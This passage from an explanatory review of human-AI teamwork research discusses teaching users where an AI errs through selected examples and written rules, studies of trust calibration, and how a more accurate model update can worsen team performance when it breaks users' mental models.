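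2. For each case and each possible radius around it, calculate how much the team's total loss would fall if she learned that example. Reject any radius that includes too many cases with a different better decider.
3. Add the example and radius that reduce the loss most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough examples.

A greedy algorithm takes the best available step each time, without planning ahead. In the strictest version of this one, the same decider must be better on every case within the radius.

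Suppose a doctor has records of six patients, and patients count as similar if they are close in age. She accepts a classifier's advice on patients for whom her own chance of error is at least 30%, but those happen to be the patients the classifier gets wrong.

| Patient's age | Classifier | Doctor's chance of error alone | Better decider | What she does at first | Expected errors at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
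| 32 | Right | 10% | Classifier | Decides alone | 0.1 |
| 41 | Wrong | 40% | Doctor | Accepts | 1 |
| 46 | Wrong | 40% | Doctor | Accepts | 1 |
| 52 | Wrong | 40% | Doctor | Accepts | 1 |
| 62 | Right | 20% | Classifier | Decides alone | 0.2 |
| 70 | Right | 20% | Classifier | Decides alone | 0.2 |

She starts with 3.5 expected errors. The algorithm first considers each patient as a possible example. The 46-year-old's case would teach her to decide alone. The nearest patient for whom the AI would decide better is 32, so the lesson can cover anyone less than 14 years from 46. That includes the 41- and 52-year-olds, and expected errors fall by 0.6 for each of the three patients, or 1.8 in total. An example at 41 could cover only patients less than nine years away, because the 32-year-old is nine years younger. It would cover two patients and reduce expected errors by 1.2, as would an example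 at 52.

The algorithm therefore chooses the 46-year-old, which leaves 1.7 expected errors. It next chooses the 62-year-old, with a radius of less than ten years. This teaches the doctor to accept the advice for the two oldest patients and leaves 1.3 expected errors. The 70-year-old would work equally well as the second example. A third example, the 32-year-old, would reduce the expected errors by only another 0.1.

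After two examples, a new patient aged 57 falls within both radii. His age is closer to 62 than to 46, so the doctor accepts the classifier's advice. A patient aged 20 falls within neither radius, so the doctor uses her old rule.

The example also shows why the radius has to be consistent. A radius of 24 years around the 46-year-old would at first prevent the same 1.8 errors, because the doctor already decides alone for the 32- and 62-year-olds, but it would teach her a false rule about them. To show her where the lesson stops applying, the teacher presents the 52-year-old, the least similar patient inside the consistent radius, and the 32-year-old, just outside it.

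Mozannar and colleagues prove that the strict version achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest reduction in loss possible with a set of the same size. To prove this, they assume that people learn exactly the radius they are taught.

Careful selection matters most when there are few examples. In a simulation with a real image classifier, the artificial learner recognized six of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. Four selected examples raised the team's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four chosen only as typical images raised it to 94.6%. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%.

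### The HotpotQA experiment

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on people using HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia passages. They removed one supporting sentence from each question's passages to give people a reason to use the AI.

The researchers first examined a leading model for this task but found only a few small groups of questions on which it did badly, and they could see no theme in one of those groups. They therefore simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer, politics and plants, and always wrong on the others, which made its error boundary much simpler than the real model's.

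The researchers recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. One group studied nine selected examples in the four steps described above. A second group studied 18 examples chosen with LIME, a method that highlights the words most influential in an AI's answer. Its members solved nine and wrote lessons, then read the other nine. They did not see the related cases or the description of similar cases. The third group received no teaching.

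Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. People in the two taught groups could reread their lessons, but had to decide whether to use the AI without seeing its answer. People who had not been taught could see the AI's answer before deciding.

The table shows average F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The AI alone scored 46.7.

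| Group | Overall score | Questions left to the AI | Score on questions left to the AI | Score on questions people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | 58.2 | 55% | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| – correct lessons (25 people) | 62.8 | 53% | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| – other lessons (25 people) | 53.5 | 59% | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 45% | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| – correct lessons (14 people) | 56.5 | 53% | 44.6 | 70.0 |
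| – other lessons (36 people) | 52.0 | 44% | 49.9 | 53.7 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 49% | 57.8 | 57.6 |

The people taught with selected examples scored about the same overall as those without teaching. On the questions they answered themselves, they did better than both the untaught group (*t* = 2.9, *p* < .05) and the LIME group (*t* = 3.2, *p* = .001). But they did worse than the untaught group on the questions they left to the AI (*t* = 2.0, *p* < .05). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people who could see the AI's answer sometimes pressed its button because they had already reached the same answer.

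The researchers also read the lessons without knowing the writers' scores. A correct lesson named a topic, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Half of the people taught with selected examples wrote correct lessons, compared with 28% of the LIME group (*t* = 2.3, *p* = .02). Among those taught with selected examples, people who wrote correct lessons scored 9 points higher overall than the rest (significant at the .01 level).

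### Did the lessons cause the higher scores?

As in the assembly-line game, people with better mental models may have done better for other reasons, such as being better readers, so the 9-point difference is not a fair measure of how much teaching can help.

The scores suggest that reading ability explains much of the difference. Knowing the AI's weak topics should mainly improve a person's score on the questions she leaves to it. But people with correct lessons outscored the others by only 3.4 points on those questions, compared with 13.3 points on the questions they answered themselves. Trying harder when they knew the AI would fail probably doesn't explain this, because they spent less time on each question, averaging 0.54 minutes against 0.68. In the LIME group, people with correct lessons did no better than the others on the questions they left to the AI.

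Correct lessons may still have had a small effect. Judging from the averages, people who wrote them let the AI answer 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong, compared with 63% and 55% for people who wrote other lessons. Even with a correct rule on the screen, people often failed to follow it. Both groups were far from using the AI perfectly. Someone who left exactly the right seven questions to it and scored 60% on the other eight would have scored about 79% overall.

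Comparing whole groups, which were randomly assigned, avoids the problem of reading ability. In that comparison, people taught with selected examples did 5.3 points better overall than people taught with LIME examples. But the experiment can't show how much better selected examples were than no teaching, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answers. Measuring that would require an untaught group that saw the same screen as the taught groups.

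### What about the other half?

Of the 25 people who did not write correct lessons, 11 wrote something irrelevant. The other 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question instead of its topic. One concluded that the AI "isn't good at comparing media release dates" after an example that was supposed to be about movies.

That was a reasonable guess, since the question involved both movies and comparing dates. The algorithm grouped questions by the text of their passages, while this person grouped them by the kind of reasoning they required. The related cases were meant to resolve the ambiguity, but for many people they did not.

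A designer could check whether people have learned each lesson by asking them to predict the AI's success on new cases, then give more examples to those who predict badly. The designer could also state the lesson directly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a later method in which a language model writes the lessons as rules.

### What the method assumes

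The algorithm treats the AI as fixed, so an update can turn an old lesson into bad advice.

It also treats the person's own skill as fixed and known. Mozannar and colleagues tested how much knowing this skill matters by simulating learners who were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. Before teaching, the learners' accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below what they would have achieved by always choosing perfectly between themselves and the AI. The table shows the gap that remained after 30 examples.

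| What the algorithm knew | Gap after teaching |
|---|---|
| Everything | 6.4 points |
| Everything except the learner's prior rule | 6.9 points |
| Everything, but the learner misjudged each radius | 9.7 points |
| Everything except the learner's error rates | 13.5 points |
| Neither the prior rule nor the error rates, and the learner misjudged each radius | 15.1 points |

Teaching lost most of its benefit when the algorithm lacked the learner's error rates, but estimates of those rates could each be off by up to 25 percentage points with no noticeable effect. In the HotpotQA experiment, however, the algorithm had neither people's error rates nor their prior rules. It chose one example from each of nine topics, which someone who knew the topics could have done by hand. The experiment therefore tests the four teaching steps better than it tests the full selection method.

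A person's skill may also change during training. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI assistance only during training later averaged 71.0% accuracy on their own, compared with 67.8% for those who never had it. As people improve, they may begin to outperform the AI on cases where they once needed its help.

The similarity measure is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Mozannar and colleagues suggest either taking it from a neural network, which is easy, or learning it from the person's own judgments. People can draw mistaken lessons, like those about question types, when their idea of similarity differs from the algorithm's.

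### Later studies of examples and practice

Another 2021 study, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used a model of the learner to choose examples and got more encouraging results. According to the study, people tend to assume that an AI will make the same judgments they would. The chosen examples helped people predict the AI's judgments, mainly by making them better at spotting its errors, but people also became slightly worse at recognizing when it was right. The study measured people's predictions, not their decisions with the AI's help.

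He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, found no benefit from practicing on hand-picked cases. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants practiced on eight hand-picked ones, correcting the AI's explanations and saying whether its advice was right before seeing the answers. The others judged the same eight without feedback.

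Trained participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and they switched to the AI's answer less often when they disagreed with it. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. The AI was wrong on half of the training cases but only a fifth of the others, so the training made it look much less reliable than it was. However, the training may not have caused the decline, because changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the trained and untrained groups.

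He et al. chose the cases by how informative the explanations were and decided at random which advice would be wrong. The cases therefore did not teach a pattern in the AI's errors, so the study did not test the method of Mozannar et al.

Examples with too few errors may also be dangerous. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment apparently had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so it doesn't show how much the first ten suggestions contributed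 to the lower accuracy. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends training clinicians on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, but does not test this.

Selected cases need to show people where the AI errs without misleading them about how often it does. A teacher could state the AI's overall accuracy and explain that the training includes extra errors. Overall figures may not be enough by themselves, though. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists diagnose prostate cancer from 75 scans with an AI's help. At least a month later, each radiologist saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help, then read 100 more scans. They followed the AI more often, but their diagnoses did not improve significantly,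 and the AI alone still did better. The summary may not explain why they followed the AI more, because in the second round they also saw its answer before forming their own opinion.

Two studies of students using language models suggest that practice may be important. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high school seniors who read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use still accepted many wrong answers to math puzzles. Across the study, students adopted 52.1% of the incorrect suggestions. In a study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, Clerc (2026) tested a two-hour workshop that combined explanation with procedural training. Trained pupils solved more science problems correctly, rejected more vague prompts and were more likely to ask follow-up questions when needed. The studies differed in too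 many ways to show that practice explains the different results, and neither used selected examples to teach students where a particular model errs.

As the disaster relief experiment suggested, knowing that an AI is probably wrong doesn't raise the team's accuracy if the person has no better answer. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing whether people can predict the model's failures. In its study of 20 people, 18 predicted failures better after training with written descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Everyone answered the same questions before and after training, and there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

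## Do written rules and descriptions of AI behavior help?

In the HotpotQA experiment, only half of the people who studied selected examples wrote a correct lesson. A teacher could write the lesson for them, but someone would then have to find rules that are true of the AI, and users would have to remember those rules and recognize when they apply.

### Finding regions and describing them

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that automatically searches for groups of similar cases where people should change how much they rely on the AI, then uses a language model to describe each group.

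The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pictures or text, with similar items getting similar numbers. The model that the researchers used for pictures puts pictures and text in the same space, so a photo of a highway at night lies near the words "highway at night". A region of this space has a center *c* and a radius γ. A case with embedding *e* and AI answer *a* falls inside the region if

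‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < γ

The weights *w* make some dimensions count more than others. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each past case, record the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's answer without help, and whether people with access to the AI used its answer.
2. Search for the center, radius and weights of the region where a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore it", would prevent the most errors compared with what people do now.
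3. Keep the region if it is neither too small nor too large, the same instruction is right for most of its cases, and it prevents enough errors.
4. Repeat until there are enough regions. As with selected examples, overlapping regions vote, and people follow their old habits outside them all.

Suppose a region holds 100 photos. A driver alone would get 85 right, and the AI would get 70 right. If she uses the AI's answer on a random half, she makes 22.5 errors on average. Ignoring the AI would reduce that to 15, so the region's gain is 7.5 fewer errors.

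The algorithm first gives the language model 15 cases from inside a region and five from outside, and the model writes a description of the region. The algorithm then searches for two counterexamples, the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst. It gives these to the model too, and the model writes a new description.

In the researchers' example, the region contains photos of highways at night without cars. The first description covered highways at night in any weather but didn't mention the absence of cars, because the photos' captions mentioned cars only when they were present. One counterexample was a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description specified "a clear and uncongested highway during the night". With an instruction added, the rule might be "Ignore the AI on uncongested highways at night."

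### Lessons and recommendations

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos taken from cars, with help from an object-detection model. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. GPT-3.5 provided suggested answers with one-sentence explanations. Each person judged 20 photos or answered 15 questions per condition.

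The researchers separated two ways of using the rules, as lessons before the task and as recommendations during it. In the lessons, people tried a case from each region, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the region's description, its instruction and more examples. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The recommendations appeared next to the AI's answer whenever a case fell within a region. Everyone who worked with the AI also read a card listing its accuracy overall and on certain kinds of cases.

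| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Seconds per photo | Exam questions: accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| – with lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| – with recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
| – with both | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |
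| – with practice but no descriptions | 80.4% | 6.8 | – | – |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with working with the AI without lessons (*p* = .042 after correction for multiple tests). None of the other improvements was statistically significant. The 50 people who took the lessons also worked with recommendations for part of the test. With the recommendations, they pressed the "Use AI Answer" button on 66.5% of photos, compared with 25.5% without, and their accuracy fell to about that of the AI alone.

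On the exam questions, lessons made no difference. Recommendations without lessons added about 6 seconds per question and lowered accuracy by 5 points, though the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction (*p* = .101).

The written rules probably did not produce the gain on traffic lights. Four of the ten descriptions mention "city streets and highways", and most of them cover several kinds of weather and traffic, so a driver would struggle to tell which one applied. Seven mention traffic lights, but people's task was to decide whether a photo contained one. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% on photos with none, which people also could not apply directly without already knowing the answer.

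People may have learned more from the practice, feedback and example photos than from the descriptions. One group practiced on cases from regions found by an older method and got feedback but no descriptions. It scored only 2.2 points lower than the group that got full lessons, a difference that could easily be chance with about 50 people in each group.

The rules for the exam questions were much clearer, but they did not help. They named topics such as psychology, marketing, anatomy and calculation, partly because the researchers had given the algorithm each question's subject. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues suggest that the rules did not help because the AI was much more accurate than the people, who scored only 52.8% alone and so often had no better answer. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations also included a statement that it could not answer, which warned people without any rule.

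### Descriptions written by developers

Developers often know some of an AI's weaknesses from testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes telling users about them through behavior descriptions, which are short statements of how the AI performs on a particular kind of case. One example is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. The paper recommends descriptions that are simple, that help the user decide whether and how to override the AI, and that cover only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore constant warnings.

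The researchers recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers and descriptions of the AI's behavior. They later excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check.

Each person judged 30 cases. The AI's answers were scripted so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group, and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, although participants were told it was 90%. The descriptions, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", appeared beside the ten cases in the weak groups.

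| Task | The AI's weak groups | All cases: AI with descriptions compared with no AI | Weak groups: AI with descriptions compared with AI alone | Ordinary cases: AI with descriptions compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher | No significant difference | 10 to 31 points higher |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference | 1 to 10 points higher |
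| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher | Higher on woodpeckers only | Higher |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions of an AI's failures to improve people's performance by helping them correct those failures. This clearly happened only with woodpeckers. People who had the AI but no descriptions did worse on woodpeckers than people without the AI, and adding the descriptions removed that harm. More of the improvement came from ordinary cases, outside the described failures. The researchers suggest that when people can attribute an AI's errors to a few known groups of cases, they trust it more on other cases.

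The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the table may suggest. People who had the AI without descriptions also did better on ordinary cases than people working alone. Adding descriptions made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. The study therefore shows that an AI with descriptions can be better than no AI, but it doesn't show that the descriptions improve a team's overall results. With about 25 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

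The hotel reviews also show how hard it can be to act on a description. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it in both weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. People who worked alone averaged 56%, and people given descriptions probably averaged around 70%, judging from the middle of the confidence interval. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A description might have worked better if it had also told people to choose the opposite answer.

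No aid could have helped much on the satellite task, because people already got about 90% right on their own and noticed many of the AI's errors without a warning.

Users in this study did not have to remember the descriptions, because the software showed each one when it applied. That is easy to do for reviews under 50 words but harder for "meadows and golf courses", because if software could reliably identify those images, the warning would be unnecessary. A real system could show the warning whenever the AI answered "meadow" or "golf course", but it would miss meadows and golf courses that the AI had mistaken for something else.

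### How many errors can a few rules cover?

The scripted AI made eight errors in 30 cases, and seven were in the two groups with descriptions. Stringham and colleagues examined whether the errors of real language models are as concentrated. They use two measures for a group of questions:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

High coverage alone is not enough, so the researchers counted a group as worth teaching only if the model got at least one in three of the group's questions wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

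They applied this to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5, five skills were worth teaching users about, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one was, and it covered 11.2%. A user who perfectly learned the rule about that skill would still have no warning for almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but rules can cover only the patterns that someone has found.

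These figures also show that rules can quickly become outdated. At least four of the five rules for GPT-3.5 would no longer meet the threshold for GPT-4o. A user who kept following those rules would override the newer model on problems it usually gets right.

Automatic methods do not reliably find the patterns that exist in a model's failures. Stringham and colleagues had already identified subjects where models were weak, and they scored several methods' descriptions against them, with higher scores for closer matches. On MMLU mathematics, the method from Mozannar, Lee and colleagues scored 2.40, while giving GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common scored 4.47. But no method was best for every model and set of questions. Missing these patterns may also help explain why lessons did not work on the exam questions.

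A true rule can also lead users to override the AI too often. Stringham and colleagues would turn a pattern such as "linear equations in one variable" into an instruction not to use the model for those equations. At the threshold, the model still gets two-thirds of them right, so a student who can solve only half would lower her accuracy from 67% to 50% by following the instruction. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues' method avoids this in principle because it compares the AI with people. But it uses people's average skill, and a rule that helps an average user can harm a weaker one.

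### Setting expectations in advance

Finding detailed rules takes work, so designers often give users a general idea of an AI's limits instead. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three ways of doing this with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. The three were a gauge showing that the assistant was 50% accurate, example sentences with the assistant's decisions, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer highlights.

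In a first study, with 116 people after exclusions, those who saw the gauge expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who didn't. The gauge showed 50%, so it moved expectations only part of the way.

In a second study, 325 people each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were 50% accurate, but one made eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other made two false alarms and missed eight requests. People rated the version with more false alarms as about 71% accurate and the other as about 58%, probably because ignoring a false highlight is easier than finding a missed request and scheduling the meeting by hand. The three techniques made people more willing to accept the version that missed more requests, raising its average acceptance rating from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7. They had no significant effect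 on acceptance of the other version, or of the two versions combined.

The gauge, examples and slider also did not improve people's accuracy on the emails. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to prevent disappointment, and people spent an average of only 15 seconds looking at what they were shown. None of the three indicated which emails to check, so there was little reason to expect better decisions.

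More detailed warnings may not do much better. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The most detailed of five introductions showed a confident and an uncertain prediction, and warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's answer. Compared with an introduction without examples, this one had small and inconsistent effects on people's ratings of individual predictions. It had no clear effect on their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers accounted for earlier differences between people.

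Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. But much of this difference could come from how the researchers measured the gap. If everyone rated their trust at 70% whatever they saw, the gap would be zero for a set where the AI was 70% accurate and 20 points for a set where it was 50% accurate. The set would then explain all of the variation, even though nobody had noticed any difference. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%. The study also did not measure participants' decisions.

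Chatbots often display a permanent reminder that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a disclaimer in a study of 400 people, along with highlighting uncertain words and leaving the final answer out of the advice. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

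With all three methods, people accepted bad advice less often, but they generally accepted good advice less often too. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. It may have helped there because people could recheck a written argument but not an estimate of the number of beans in a photo. Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence rose more after a wrong choice about the advice than after a right one.

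Even specific documentation can make people too cautious. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI agent on a simulated surveillance mission. Some first read about the agent, some trained alongside it, and some had no preparation. Those who read about the agent were the fastest to adopt sophisticated team strategies, but they also avoided risks, which kept them from scoring high. The most useful information covered how the agent made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured training and free exploration of the system.

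## How can a more accurate update make a team perform worse?

Developers usually judge an update by whether it makes the AI more accurate overall. A user's results depend on how accurate the AI is on the cases she leaves to it, and that accuracy can fall while overall accuracy rises. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has used a readmission classifier for a year. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a classifier that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she follows the bad advice and makes the wrong decision for some of these patients.

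Suppose the doctor sees 700 elderly patients and 300 younger ones, and the old classifier makes all 50 of its errors on the younger patients. As in the earlier example, a review costs $100 and a wrong decision costs $1,000. She reviews the 300 younger patients and accepts the advice on everyone else, which costs $30,000 and leads to no wrong decisions. The new classifier makes only 20 errors, but all on elderly patients. If she still reviews only the younger patients, she spends the same $30,000 on reviews, which now catch no errors, and the 20 errors cost another $20,000.

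Her costs have risen from $30,000 to $50,000, although the classifier makes 30 fewer errors. If she had known where the new classifier failed, she could have stopped reviewing patients, because even among elderly patients the chance of an error is below 3%. Her costs would then have fallen to $20,000.

### When is an update compatible?

Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software that depends on the program still works with the new version. Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to a user's beliefs. Let *h*₁ be the old model and *h*₂ the new one, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) be true if *u* is the right action for input *x*. The update is locally compatible with the user's mental model, *m*, if

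∀*x*, [*m*(*x*) ∧ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

The new model must be right on every input where the old model was right and the user trusted it. The doctor's update fails this test. The same update could pass if the user were a colleague who never trusted the old classifier on elderly patients and reviews all of their cases himself.

A developer with thousands of users can't check an update against each person's beliefs. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition that leaves out the mental model. An update is globally compatible if

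∀*x*, *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

For an update to be locally compatible with any mental model, the new model must be right wherever the old one was. This is hard to achieve in practice because a single new error breaks the condition.

If a user keeps her habits, a locally compatible update can't make her results worse. On the inputs she leaves to the AI, the new model gets right everything the old one did and may fix some old errors, and its answers don't affect the inputs she handles herself. An incompatible update can make her results worse, but doesn't always. Suppose the old model made ten errors on the inputs where she trusts it, and the new one fixes eight of those but adds two. The update is incompatible, yet she now accepts four errors instead of ten.

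### What an update does to a player's earnings

This hypothetical example uses the assembly-line game's payoffs, not results from real players. As before, the player earns 320 cents per 100 objects by computing the 20 small circles herself, where Marvin fails, and accepting Marvin's recommendations on the rest. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, leaving 15 errors. Those errors could all fall on small circles, where she already overrides Marvin, or all on large objects, where she trusts it.

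| Player | Before the update | All 15 errors on small circles | All 15 errors on large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps computing only small circles | 80 × 4 = 320 | 80 × 4 = 320 | 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 |
| Learns the new errors perfectly | – | 85 × 4 = 340 | 85 × 4 = 340 |
| Accepts everything | 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 | 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 | 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 |

The update can add only 20 cents to the earnings of a player who understood the old Marvin perfectly, but it can take away 300. A player who never learned where Marvin fails and accepts every recommendation gains 100 cents wherever the errors occur. An update may therefore do the most harm to the people who knew the old system best.

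If a player keeps her habits, each error the update adds on objects where she trusts Marvin costs her 20 cents, because she loses the 4 cents she would have earned and pays a 16-cent penalty. Each error it removes from those objects gains her 20 cents. Errors on objects she computes don't affect her earnings, though they count equally toward Marvin's overall accuracy.

The player can eventually make up for the loss by learning where the new errors fall, but this can take a long time. When all 15 errors fall on large objects, she earns an average of 3 cents a round less than she did with the old Marvin for as long as she keeps her old habits. Once she has relearned perfectly, she earns only 0.2 cents a round more than before, so each round of delay takes 15 rounds to recover. If she needs 20 rounds to relearn, during which she would see about three new errors, she loses 60 cents and needs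 another 300 rounds to earn it back.

### Why can relearning be slow?

A player might keep track of how often Marvin is right about the objects on which she trusts him, without separating them into kinds. After the update that moves the errors to large objects, he is right about 65 of those 80 objects, or 81%. That is just above the 80% she needs, so she would still earn an average of a quarter of a cent per object and would see no reason to change what she does. She needs to discover which large objects he gets wrong, and she can't learn that from a single overall figure.

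Her estimate would also fall slowly if she included her experience with the old Marvin. In the first 75 rounds, she would see him judge all of the roughly 60 trusted objects correctly. In the next 75, he would get about 49 of 60 right. Her estimate over all 150 rounds would be 91%, far above the level at which she should start to worry. A player who knows about the update could give the old results less weight, but she would have to decide how much less.

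People may respond even more slowly than this calculation suggests, since most of the estimates in Biswas and colleagues' experiment did not change after a new answer. But the experiment kept the AI's accuracy on each task fixed, so it doesn't show how people react when their long experience with an AI suddenly stops predicting its accuracy. A player who has never lost money on a large object could be shocked by her first loss and quickly change her mind.

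Users may also fail to notice that the AI has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with 252 people who searched for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches. For each one, the software randomly used either a face recognition model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021, without saying which. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, people were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They noticed 57% of the real changes, but also thought the model had changed most of the times it hadn't.

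People can be better at noticing a steady trend. In an experiment with 153 participants, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people could tell a system whose accuracy was rising from one whose accuracy was constant or falling. But someone who correctly notices that an AI has become more accurate may be less likely to look for new errors. The doctor's classifier had improved overall, but noticing this would not have alerted her to its errors on elderly patients.

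Many people also seem to expect any change to be an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct an agent that collected colored balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent began behaving differently, which could be better or worse. The researchers told participants this before they compared the versions, but many still tended to assume their feedback had helped. This bias may be stronger than it would be for an ordinary software update, because the participants had helped cause the change and had a reason to want it to work.

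A visible change of model can have the opposite effect and prompt people to experiment. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat records from 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into similar ways of phrasing their requests. In their first sessions with GPT-4, their phrasing varied about as much as a typical new user's. However, these people had chosen to try a new model. The records also show only how they worded their requests, which may have little to do with which answers they trusted.

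### The update experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates directly in the assembly-line game. Players worked with Marvin for 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised his accuracy from 80% to 85%. The researchers divided players into three groups, which differed in what happened to the pattern of his errors:

- **Same boundary:** the formula for his errors stayed the same, although he made fewer of them.
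- **Compatible boundary:** the formula became narrower. For example, a Marvin who had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares.
- **Incompatible boundary:** the new formula included objects that he used to get right.

The formulas had two features before the update. In both groups where the formula changed, the new one had three, so the number of features can't explain a difference between these groups.

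In the researchers' graph, scores improve as players learn Marvin's first set of errors, then level off. After the update, the incompatible group's scores drop, recover as players learn the new errors, and level off again. During the disruption, players with the more accurate but incompatible Marvin did worse than the researchers estimated they would have done with no update, whereas compatible updates improved performance.

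Not all players had perfect knowledge of the old Marvin, which may explain the improvement. Those who were still accepting some of its bad advice would have benefited immediately when it began to give less. A player with perfect knowledge would gain nothing from a compatible update until she changed her habits.

### How far can the experiment be trusted?

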